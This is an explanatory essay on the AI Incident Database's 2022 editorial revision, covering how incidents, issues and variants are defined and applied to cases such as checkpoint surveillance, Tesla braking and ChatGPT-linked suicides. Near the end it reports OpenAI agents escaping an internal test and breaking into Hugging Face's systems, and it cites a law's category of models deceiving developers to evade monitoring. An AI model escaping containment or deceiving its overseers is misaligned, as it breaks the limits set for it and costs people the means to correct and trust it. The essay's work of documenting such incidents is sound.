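# Incidents, Issues and Variants: The AI Incident Database's 2022 Revision of Its Editorial Rules

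## What counted as an AI incident, and why reports piled up outside the definition

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online archive of cases in which artificial intelligence systems harmed people or came close to it. Anyone can submit a document, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether and where it belongs. The database began in 2018 as "a humble spreadsheet", its founder, the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor, said in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. The Partnership counted more than 1,000 reports at the launch (*Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, 2021). The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation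 set up for the purpose, runs the database today.

The AI Incident Database was meant to stop companies repeating one another's mistakes. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) complained that people who build and deploy AI had no collective memory. A few individuals kept lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub, but readers had to page through links to find anything relevant to a particular product. McGregor wanted something closer to the shared records of aviation and computer security, and had four kinds of user in mind. A product manager specifying a recommendation system for children could look up how YouTube Kids came to recommend inappropriate content. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a user whose "good morning" was translated as "attack them", which led to an arrest.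 An engineer working on a self-driving car could learn from the case of a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking because an image recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. Researchers could count and cite cases; a search for "policing" returned 14 incidents at the time.

### Reports and incident IDs

Contributors submit incident reports, each of which is a single source document. The editors attach each report to an incident ID, a numbered record that groups the reports about one event. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner, held 18 reports in 2020. McGregor kept all 18 instead of picking the best because people disagree about how far technology and how far human factors caused the crashes, and the archive should hold the rival accounts. Having more documents also adds more of the words that a searcher might type, and the number of documents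 is a rough sign of public interest. At first the incident records had no titles, partly because the companies and non-profits behind the project would have struggled to agree on them.

Editors now write a title and a short summary for each record, but they still keep the evidence separate from the record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the second version of the editors' rulebook, gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper reports it, and later a regulator opens an investigation. Editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing record because no new incident has occurred. They do the same with a lawsuit, a recall or an apology.

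The archive has grown a good deal since its launch. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and McGregor counted 6,173 reports by May 2026. Record numbers are not a reliable count of incidents, because editors who merge two records retire one number and redirect it to the other. A single record can also represent many victims. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 records were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users were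 affected.

### Why "incident"

In the NIST talk, McGregor explained the choice of "incident" by ruling out other names the project might have used. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" do not cover intentional harm. McGregor called "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" "not event-y" because they name a condition, which can last for years without anything happening. "Catastrophe", "misuse", "recall" and "crash" were too specific.

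The reasoning at the time was probably less tidy than this. The 2020 paper has "AI Failures" in its title, and in it McGregor described incidents as "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world". Deliberate harm was also rare in the 100 incidents that one taxonomy on the AI Incident Database site covers: 72 were probable accidents, 4 were deliberate or expected, and 24 were unclear. The choice of word matters more now because the editors of 2026 routinely record cases such as fraudsters' deepfakes. These do what their makers want, so "malfunction" would not cover them.

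The word "incident" refers to an event, so choosing it left the founders without a name for a danger that had not yet led to any event.

### The definition, word by word

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the revision in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Their short definition of an AI incident was "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The editors' longer wording adds that the harm is to people, property or the environment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the longer wording with McGregor's earlier framing, in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. They identify the added list as the refinement. The changes from "caused" to "implicated" and from harm to "alleged" harm arguably matter more to an editor assessing a news story.

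"Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate. They word the records to match. While a lawsuit is pending, the record's title includes "allegedly" or "reportedly". Once a court or regulator has found a violation, the editor states the finding outright. If the case settles without an admission, "allegedly" stays. In a December 2022 blog post with the same title as the paper, McGregor and colleagues wrote that most decisions about a report depend on whether someone is alleging that it meets the stricter criteria. A database built on press reports could hardly do otherwise. In the taxonomy of 100 incidents, it was unclear in 44 whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred.

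But the word "alleged" also makes every record depend on a person who notices the harm and complains. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist takes up the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having alleged the harm it did.

Atherton and McGregor interpret "harm" broadly, listing physical danger and injury, psychological harm, financial loss, property damage, injury to reputation, interference with civil liberties, institutional or political harm, and environmental damage. The harm need not be severe. An erroneous court filing may qualify even if a lawyer later corrects it, and so may an unjustified account suspension. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of users does not qualify unless somebody suffers more than inconvenience.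 The editor judges where inconvenience ends and harm begins.

A "near harm" is an event that could readily have caused harm but was stopped by something outside the AI system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because a built-in safeguard contained it. A voice-cloning scam is likewise a near harm if a bank employee steps in just as the victim is about to transfer money. Paeth and colleagues classify Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as a near harm because, on their reading, only the surroundings kept the cars from hurting anyone.

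The line between inside and outside the system is less firm than the robot examples make it seem. Under the same 2026 guide, an "AI system" can include human operators and the workflow around them. A passer-by who cuts the power is clearly outside the system, but a safety operator whose job is to stand by the switch may be part of it. In that case, the shutdown looks like a safeguard working as designed, and there is nothing to record. The two examples do not settle whether such an operator counts as part of the system.

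An "event" is something that happened to someone in a particular setting at a particular time. It can be a single occurrence or a traceable series of them, but not a trend or a general criticism of a product.

An AI system is "implicated" when it played an important part in the chain of events that produced the harm, though not necessarily the only or the main part. Atherton and McGregor give editors a version of the legal but-for test to decide this. The editor imagines the event without whatever the system did, produced, failed to do or had the authority to do, and asks whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way". If it would, the system is not implicated. For example, if a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls, no AI system is implicated, because the data would have leaked whatever the company meant to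 do with it. In a voice-cloning scam, the AI system is implicated because the swindler could have targeted the same victim without the cloned voice, but hardly in the same way.

Paeth and colleagues concede that the test depends on a counterfactual, which nobody can observe, and that even a developer with full access to the system sometimes cannot determine the answer. The words "probably" and "substantially" in the 2026 version give an editor some room for judgment. Implicating a system is not a finding of fault, since the system may have had no defect and its developer may have broken no law.

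### Five questions for an editor

In the October 2026 guide Atherton and McGregor turn the definition into a test for each submission:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of occurrences?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Is that system causally implicated?
4. Is there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Is the evidence adequate, with at least one source that supports the essential event?

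A collision involving an automated driving system meets all five criteria, as does a false AI-generated video of a political candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. The leak of employee data fails on causation, so the editors leave it out of the database. A research paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack fails because there is no event, but the editors keep it as an AI issue. The 2022 revision created this category for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. Before the revision, the editors had no category for such papers.

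### How the backlog formed

McGregor and colleagues describe the older criteria only briefly in the 2022 paper. They credit Zachary Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with contributing to the first criteria and definition, and mention a requirement that the incident would not have occurred without an AI system. Nothing in their account suggests that the older rules included qualifiers such as "probably" or "substantially". An editor applying those rules could only accept a submission as an incident or reject it.

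Meanwhile, the project was asking for borderline reports. On its About page, the AI Incident Database describes its first 1,000 reports as "intentionally broad" and urges contributors to submit an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies, so that shared criteria can emerge from the candidates. Its page *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes the rules as adaptive, growing as editors accept and reject reports. This is a sensible way to work out where the boundary should be, but it also ensures a steady supply of reports that fall outside the definition.

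By November 2022 the editors had indexed more than 300 incidents from more than 2,000 reports. The review queue also held submissions that did not meet the criteria but that the editors were unwilling to discard because, as McGregor and colleagues put it, they advance understanding of where AI presents the potential for harm. The paper gives no total for the queue. The database's About page also lists collections of incidents, from Arnold's colleagues at Georgetown and from a group at UC Irvine, that are simply waiting to be added. More editors could clear that backlog, but not the reports that fell outside the definition, because the database had no category for them.

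The December 2022 blog post gives three headlines about AI that report no specific harmful event. One announced that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges with 97% accuracy. McGregor and colleagues thought a harmful event was inevitable, but none had happened yet. Another warned that deepfakes presented new risks for internet relationships, but gave no specific example. The last reported that slight changes to street signs could completely fool machine learning algorithms, but nobody had yet exploited this weakness on a road.

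McGregor and colleagues discuss a harder case at greatest length. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. None included a known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian, so the editors held the reports back pending such a case. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a harm to Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but that raises a problem under the causal requirement. Palestinians might also argue that removing the cameras would leave in place the harms imposed by the checkpoints' human operators, and a candidate incident may fail if the harm would persist without the AI. An editor using the 2026 wording could perhaps reply that a search by a soldier and a scan by a facial recognition system are not substantially the same harm. The editors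 of 2022 had a stricter rule and only two possible outcomes. Holding the reports back let them avoid a controversial decision, but it also meant that an archive founded to prevent harm would have no record of the checkpoints until the system had misidentified someone and the error had become known.

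## Issues: recording a harm that has not happened or has not been detected

McGregor and colleagues proposed the AI issue to give editors a place for reports like those from the checkpoints. They define an issue as an alleged harm by an AI system that "has yet to occur or be ...". The paper's abstract describes an issue as the risk of a harm event, but the definition is wider because it also covers harms that may already have happened without being detected.

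The harm must be alleged, so somebody has to suspect it. Nobody suspects that the lender's credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes, so an editor would have no issue to record either. If a researcher examined the model and warned that it was probably turning away creditworthy borrowers, the editor could record an issue without identifying any of them.

Some headlines in the December 2022 blog post fit the definition better than others. The street-sign story fits best, because researchers had demonstrated the weakness but no one had exploited it on a road. The story about China's AI prosecutor mentioned no wrongly charged defendant. If the system was 97% accurate, about three in a hundred of its decisions would be wrong, which is presumably why McGregor and colleagues called a harmful event inevitable. But once prosecutors start using such a system, a wrongful charge may go unnoticed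 outside the courtroom. The harm would then have occurred undetected, and the editors would still be working from the same news story.

The story about deepfakes in online relationships lacked only a specific example. Fraudsters had probably deceived people this way by the end of 2022, and some victims must have detected it, but not in a document that an editor could use. For this story to count as an issue, "detected" has to mean something like "documented well enough to identify a case".

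The editors later widened the definition to "harm or near harm", a wording that Paeth and colleagues give in 2024 and that the 2026 guide keeps. The incident definition also includes near harm, but a close call is an incident only if it has been documented. One that has not happened yet or that nobody noticed is an issue. The wider definition brings in unnoticed close calls but adds few future events, since a system that might nearly injure someone might also injure them. Paeth and colleagues call issues "incidents waiting to happen", which describes the risks well but leaves out the undetected harms.

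### The checkpoint reports

The checkpoints were the main case for the new category. The editors were holding back at least nine reports until someone documented a misidentification, which would let them create a new record and attach the reports to it. The alternative was to treat the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights. On that view, the harm began when the system came into use and affects everyone the cameras scan, including people they identify correctly.

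Whether that harm passes the but-for test depends on how an editor describes it. Without the cameras, Palestinians would still face much of the harm they suffer at checkpoints, but their faces would no longer be automatically matched against a database.

The paper argues that filing the reports as issues would keep "salient potential harms" from being excluded entirely. This is an improvement, since readers can search for issues but could not see reports in a queue. But calling the harms "potential" favours one side. People who believe that the surveillance itself violates their rights are alleging a harm that has already happened and that they know about. An editor who files their complaint under "yet to occur or be detected" has adopted the view that only a misidentification counts as harm, while appearing to leave the question open.

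The paper's leading example of an issue seems to have become an incident by about the time the paper came out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 368* concerns Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that Israeli soldiers used to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank. It holds ten reports, among them a 2019 story about facial recognition at checkpoints. These are probably the reports that the paper describes as held back, although nothing in the record confirms it. The editors named Palestinians living in the West Bank as the harmed party, and their description mentions monitoring but not misidentification. Schwartz and Lam (2022), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed Incident 377 on 14 November 2022, so the editors had probably numbered the Blue Wolf record by then.

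The AI Incident Database eventually recorded an alleged misidentification in *Incident 659*, which covers a facial recognition programme in Gaza and mentions the detention of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha on 19 November 2023. The editors gave it its own record and linked the Blue Wolf record to it as a similar incident. A separate record was reasonable because the two name different suppliers and places. The editors also listed Gaza's general public and the privacy of its residents among the harmed parties, so they did not limit the harm to the man the system had allegedly misidentified.

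Atherton and McGregor give editors firmer grounds for this in the 2026 guide. They list interference with civil liberties as a harm and tell editors to tag privacy as a harmed interest when an incident itself intrudes on it. For claims about continuing surveillance, the editor asks whether the source describes a bounded deployment with traceable decisions or transactions. If the source describes only a general risk, the report is an issue. An army's use of a named app on the residents of a particular territory looks much more like a bounded deployment, and these rules do not require the app to make a mistake. The but-for test still applies, however, and the guide has no worked example in which soldiers were already doing something similar by hand.

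### Arguments from computer security, aviation and incentives

McGregor and colleagues took the idea of two categories partly from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the shared numbering system for publicly known software security flaws. They say that CVE treats events, such as the exposure of a web server that holds private data, separately from risks, such as a known flaw in the server's software library. An exposure may prompt people to address the flaw, they add, but people should act without waiting for one. An AI issue can therefore serve as a warning that an incident is likely unless the people deploying such systems address it.

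The point about acting early is a good one and does not depend on CVE, but the description of CVE is less reliable. Paeth and colleagues describe CVE as a catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, which makes it a list of risks with no separate category for break-ins. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the programme, originally used "exposure" to mean a configuration problem or software mistake that an attacker could use as a stepping stone into a system, which is another kind of weakness rather than a break-in. CVE is therefore a precedent for listing dangers before anyone comes to harm, but not for dividing a database between dangers and events.

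The paper also leaves out CVE's most useful feature, a single identifier for each flaw that everybody can cite. The identifier that McGregor and colleagues designed has places for an incident number and a variant number but not for an issue number, so ten articles about the same weakness would have no number in common.

Their second comparison is with aviation databases, which separate "accidents" from less serious "incidents" according to whether there was death, injury or enough damage. According to the paper, accidents in the United States must always be reported, while incidents must be reported only if an authority demands it. McGregor and colleagues conclude that tiers allow different reporting requirements, and they expect AI regulators to develop something similar.

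The aviation comparison supports having two tiers, but not the two proposed. Aviation accidents and incidents are both events that happened to an aircraft, and they differ in severity. The AI Incident Database would class both as incidents if an AI system were implicated and the less serious event were at least a near harm. Neither category corresponds to an issue, which may involve no event at all.

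The argument about incentives concerns countries that may in future penalise companies for failing to disclose AI incidents. A company may be unsure whether something that went wrong meets the legal definition, and reporting it as an incident could look like an admission. A category that did not presume an incident would let the company report first and leave the classification until later. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a regulator could encourage this by waiving penalties.

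The argument is plausible, though the paper offers no evidence for it. Waiving penalties probably matters more than having a separate category, since a regulator could also waive them for a provisional incident report. Companies could also use a lower tier for events they would rather not call incidents, so someone has to check what they file there. Only a regulator could offer the incentive, because the AI Incident Database has no power to penalise anyone and works mostly from press reports.

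### Where lawmakers drew the line

McGregor and colleagues predicted that different jurisdictions would shift the boundary between incidents and issues. The first body to test this against was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which they were advising. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that then had 38 member states, was working on a shared definition of an AI incident, and the paper acknowledges its influence. In the December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues wrote that the Responsible AI Collaborative was giving input to an OECD working group on a similar two-tier framework.

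The OECD published its definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), in which Perset and Aranda thank Paeth for initial research, stocktaking and drafting, and McGregor for feedback. The resemblance between the two schemes therefore does not independently support the 2022 paper.

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. They define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, and they include near misses. The AI Incident Database treats near harms as incidents. For example, it records Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as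 Incident 8, but this would be a hazard under the OECD's definition if nobody was harmed.

The explicit mention of human rights supports the opposite classification in the surveillance case. The OECD runs its own monitor of news stories about AI. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each event and then each article about it, and the event takes the most common label among the articles. The monitor's entry *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022) concerns a requirement that soldiers upload data and photographs of at least 50 Palestinians per shift. The models labelled the event an "incident", on the ground that the system's use had directly violated human rights and privacy. The label is not an official OECD view, but it shows how readily the definition covers a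 harm that involves no misidentification.

Perset and Aranda also leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards it wants to address. The European Union's choice was narrower. The text of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, which they reproduce, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
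- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The text covers infringements of fundamental rights, whether or not they are serious, but it does not cover near misses.

California set a much higher threshold for reporting. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report within 15 days of discovery. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the other after a loss of control. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The fourth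 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some of these categories to cases that "actually result in harm".

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that a state emergency services official told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The event appears to qualify as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules, because Atherton and McGregor count a security failure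 as an incident when an AI system's unsafe authority leads to actual unauthorised access.

The jurisdictions do differ, as McGregor and colleagues predicted, but mostly not along the boundary they had in mind. The break-in at Hugging Face happened and OpenAI detected it, so it cannot be an issue in the paper's sense. California did not require a report of it because it was not severe enough, and aviation also separates its two tiers by severity. Yet the state does require reports of some risks that have harmed nobody. A model's deception can qualify without any resulting harm, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

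The law also affects companies' incentives to report. Incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so a company risks less by filing one. But the form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which presupposes the status that McGregor and colleagues wanted to leave open. The law encourages voluntary reports only about less powerful models, so a frontier developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies has no lower tier to use. OpenAI made the Hugging Face break-in public anyway, so a lower tier is evidently not always necessary. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

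### "Issue" or "hazard"

In 2024 Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard", the more common word in product safety, to become the dominant term, and wrote that they would harmonise the database's issues with the OECD's hazards. Two years later Atherton and McGregor still use "issue" and do not explain why they kept it. They do use "hazard" in the instructions for the submission form, where an editor chooses "Issue" for "a hazard or concern without a qualifying event".

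The editors could easily change the label, but matching the OECD's categories would be harder, because they would have to move near harms out of the incident collection or persuade the OECD to classify near misses as incidents. They would also need a category for harms that may have happened undetected, which the OECD's definition of a hazard does not mention.

The 2026 guide is more useful on how to sort individual reports. Its examples usually turn on whether anything happened outside a test, a draft or a general argument:

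| Subject | Incident | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| Security weakness | Attackers exploit it, or a real target narrowly escapes harm | Researchers report it, with no harm from its use |
| Deceptive image or video | Someone circulates it to defraud investors or mislead voters | Someone generates it in a laboratory demonstration |
| AI-assisted propaganda | A source documents a particular campaign and its harm | A source warns that AI could be used for propaganda |
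| Discrimination | A system makes a consequential decision about an identifiable person or group | A source reports a statistical disparity without identifiable events |

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should presume is not an incident. It includes forecasts and thought experiments, general criticism of a technology, errors confined to testing or private drafting, proof-of-concept attacks, routine downtime, and aggregate claims that nobody can trace to particular events. The list also includes stories in which AI is only a funding goal, a corporate affiliation or a destination for training data. An editor can override the presumption if a source documents a specific event that passes the tests for causation and harm.

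The list does not show which of these should become issues and which should stay out of the database. Elsewhere in the guide, proof-of-concept attacks and aggregate studies are issues, while ordinary downtime and a clearly labelled parody are normally out of scope. The examples suggest a rule that Atherton and McGregor do not state outright: a report can be an issue if it lacks only a qualifying event, but not if it also lacks a plausible harm or a causal role for AI. Some cases remain unclear under this rule. When a lawyer catches an invented citation in a private draft, the guide calls it "normally a product error or issue", so an editor could reasonably record or reject it.

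## Variants: recording the same failure many times

Some AI systems repeat a failure so often that nobody could write up every occurrence. Editors have to research, date, title and summarise each new incident, and other people may then investigate and classify it. This later work easily falls behind. Of the 750-odd incidents that Paeth and colleagues reviewed, only 214 had classifications in one of the database's two main taxonomies and 188 in the other, although the makers of the first never meant it to cover everything.

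Paeth and colleagues call the difficulty of recording repeated failures "multiplicity". A machine translation service can insult many people in the same way, and a chatbot with millions of monthly users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom invents facts. In the December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues reported that the number of indexed incidents had more than doubled that year, and they expected generative models to make the growth curve "vertical". With variants, the editors tried to avoid choosing between describing a few events in depth and listing a great many with little insight into any of them.

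### The three conditions

McGregor and colleagues define an AI incident variant as an incident that has the same causative factors as a known incident, involves the same AI system and produces similar harms.

The paper applies the definition to the disputed checkpoints. If someone reported every error the facial recognition system made there, the first misidentification would become an incident and each later one a variant, because the system, its goals, its technical failings, the harms and the harmed population would all be the same. Goals and technical failings presumably spell out "causative factors", but the definition doesn't mention the harmed population. If the cameras misidentified a foreign aid worker, the definition would still allow a variant, while the paper's reasoning might not. Even among Palestinians, one error might delay a man for ten minutes and another might put a man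 in detention overnight, and it is doubtful whether those harms are similar.

McGregor and colleagues also meant variants to cover text generators such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports. Editors would group these under the first incident with similar factors. Incident 464, in which ChatGPT gave people convincing citations to works that did not exist, seems suited to this role. Later invented citations could be variants of it, but one that a lawyer files in court might not be, because the harm then falls on the judge and the other side.

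The condition about causes is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. An editor could blame a fake citation, a false accusation and bad medical advice all on the model generating plausible text without checking it. The editor could then distinguish these failures only by their harms. A more specific cause would also distinguish them, but outsiders can rarely identify one.

### Submissions without a news story

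Editors list variants under the first similar incident in the database instead of giving them their own records. A variant does not need to have been reported elsewhere, so somebody who receives a fabricated citation can submit it even if no journalist has covered it. An early copy of the AI Incident Database's *Snapchat's My AI Reported for Lacking Protection for Children* sets out both rules. Current record pages have a shorter version, followed by the question "Seen something similar?"

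A variant can rest entirely on the word of the person who submits it, which is a large exception for a database built on published sources. The exception is easier to defend for a chatbot transcript, which other people can try to reproduce, than for an error at a checkpoint. Atherton and McGregor do not repeat the exception in the 2026 guide, though the record pages still display it.

The exception makes more sense given the second aim for variants, which was to assemble large datasets of inputs that had led to harm. Developers could use these to test new systems, and safety testing would then depend less on qualitative judgment and more on measurement. McGregor and colleagues planned to start with bad generative text and then cover other kinds of system. News articles seldom include the full input and output, but a user can paste both into a form.

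A collection like this would work well for regression testing, which checks that a new version no longer fails where an old one did. It could not show how often a system fails, because people submit only the failures they notice and leave out the millions of ordinary exchanges.

### An identifier for every event

Grouping variants under one record made them difficult to cite. Each incident has a permanent web address ending in its number, but a variant has no address of its own. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a longer identifier in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, which has three parts:

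- The namespace is the authority that assigned the number. "AIID" was the only one in 2022, but the authors expected others, such as country codes.
- The incident number is the one that the record already has.
- The variant number picks out one of the events grouped under that record.

AIID:1 is Incident 1 in the AI Incident Database, as originally reported, and AIID:1.2 is variant 2 of that incident. If France set up its own database, its first record might be FR:1, which readers could distinguish from AIID:1. Older citations would still work, because a number without a variant part refers to the original incident. McGregor and colleagues do not specify whether the original counts as number 1 in its own series, so AIID:1.2 could mean either the second variant or the second event, which would be the first variant.

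The identifier was part of a plan for "federation", the sharing of data among countries, regulators, languages and companies. Several jurisdictions were considering their own databases, and the blog post announced that the AI Incident Database's software was moving towards federation. Namespaces would stop two databases from giving the same name to different events. Databases that collect the same news stories seem more likely to give different names to the same event, and namespaces would not reveal this. A variant's name also depends on an editorial decision, so editors would have to redirect the old identifier if they later merged Incident 1 into another record or gave AIID:1.2 its own record.

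There is little evidence that the identifier came into common use at the AI Incident Database itself. Paeth and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2022 paper, cited incidents by plain number in 2024, and Atherton and McGregor mention only numeric incident IDs in 2026. Another organisation may have adopted the identifier.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor now refer to each other loosely. Some of the database's record pages carry a notice about the monitor, and the monitor's entries, such as *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), have a field headed "In other databases". But even the monitor's own entries do not divide events consistently. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) combines what appears to be the Connecticut case with a teenager's suicide. Before two databases could share such records, somebody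 would have to work out which entry matched which incident.

### The rule in 2026

The original definition demands identical causes, which press reports rarely establish. Atherton and McGregor relaxed this condition and added advice for doubtful cases:

| Point | 2022 definition | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The same | The same |
| Causes | The same | Substantially similar |
| Harms | Similar | Substantially similar |
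| The system in either event is unknown | No rule | A related-incident link is usually safer |
| Merging would hide distinct actors, places, institutional responses or historical significance | No rule | The editor may create a new incident |

A related-incident link connects two records that share an actor, a mechanism, a campaign, a history of litigation or a response. Linked incidents do not necessarily have the same cause. An editor who creates a new incident instead of a variant can add a note stating whether the difference is in the system, actors, mechanism, setting or harm.

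The three conditions for a variant don't include actors or setting, and almost any two events differ in both. An editor who preferred separate records could therefore justify one nearly every time. The guide limits this mainly through the word "obscure", which requires the editor to think that merging the events would hide something worth knowing, not just that they differ.

### Three Tesla records

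Paeth and colleagues cite three Tesla records in their discussion of multiplicity, which are a fair test of both versions of the rule. Incident 145 in the AI Incident Database, *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, began with a video that an owner posted in July 2021. The car mistook the moon for a traffic light and kept trying to slow down. A Business Insider article in the same record adds that other owners' cars had misidentified billboards and Burger King signs. Those errors are good candidates for variants, but they entered the database only as details in a news story.

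The second record is Incident 434 in the AI Incident Database, *Sudden Braking by Tesla Allegedly on Self-Driving Mode Caused Multi-Car Pileup*. On 24 November 2022, a Tesla braked sharply on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and set off an eight-car crash in which nine people suffered minor injuries. The driver blamed Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

The bridge crash is not a variant of the moon incident under either rule, although in both cases a Tesla allegedly slowed down for no good reason. The reports do not establish why the car on the bridge braked, and the harms are not very similar, since the crash injured nine people and the moon incident annoyed one driver. The two cars may also have been running different systems. The title of Incident 145 names Autopilot, but the Business Insider and CNN reports attached to it discuss Full Self-Driving, which PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after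 more crashes* points out is a different product.

The editors instead linked the pileup to a record of complaints about "phantom braking", in which Teslas brake without a visible cause, and to a fatal 2018 crash involving Autopilot. Both make sense as related incidents, but the record page calls them "Similar Incidents", a term that Atherton and McGregor reserve for informal observations by researchers.

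Incident 711, *NHTSA Opens New Probe into Tesla's Autopilot*, groups far more events together. It concerns an investigation that the US road safety regulator opened in April 2024. The regulator had linked Autopilot to more than a dozen deaths and hundreds of crashes, and wanted to know whether a recall of two million cars had dealt with the danger. Editors would have had to write hundreds of entries to record every crash as an incident or a variant. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports of such accidents often lack the technical details that would distinguish one from another. Neither version of the rule helps with this, because editors cannot compare causes when the sources do not give them.

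Editors normally add a regulator's notice to an existing record, so an editor following the 2026 guide might attach these reports to an older one, *A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes*.

### Two deaths linked to ChatGPT

Applying the variant rule to the suicides of two teenage boys gives a more uncomfortable result. The AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025), Incident 1192, concerns a boy who died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design had encouraged his dependence on it and that its safeguards had failed.

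Incident 1783 concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and did not intervene when he said he intended to die. In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced what appears to be the family's lawsuit, along with two others over harm to mental health. The editors list GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, as an implicated system in both records.

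The 2022 definition, read literally, probably makes the second death a variant of the first, because the product has the same name, the alleged causes are similar and the harm is the same. An editor could object that the causes were not "the same", but the allegations in two lawsuits are not enough to settle whether they were. The 2026 wording makes it easier to show that the causes were alike. It also lets the editor keep separate records, because the families, countries and lawsuits are different.

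Separate records are surely right. One boy's death should not be listed as a numbered example under another's, and a shared record would make it easy to confuse the facts of the two cases. But someone who opens only one record may miss the pattern, so the links between records are important. The editors linked Incident 1192 to the death of a 23-year-old Texan, which has its own record in the AI Incident Database, *ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations*. The database's aggregate record on mental health crises among ChatGPT users also links to Incident 1192.

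None of the three Tesla records lists a variant, and neither does Incident 1192. Four records are too few to show that people never submit variants, but these concern popular products with repeated failures, where variants ought to appear. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues still described the category as something the database had "proposed", and they gave no count. One likely reason for the apparent lack of variants is that serious failures attract press coverage, giving editors enough material for a full record, while people who encounter trivial failures have little reason to fill in a form.

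### When the product changes

Both versions of the rule require a variant to involve the same system as the original incident, but companies often update their software. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. They do not explain how an editor should account for these updates when deciding whether an event is a variant.

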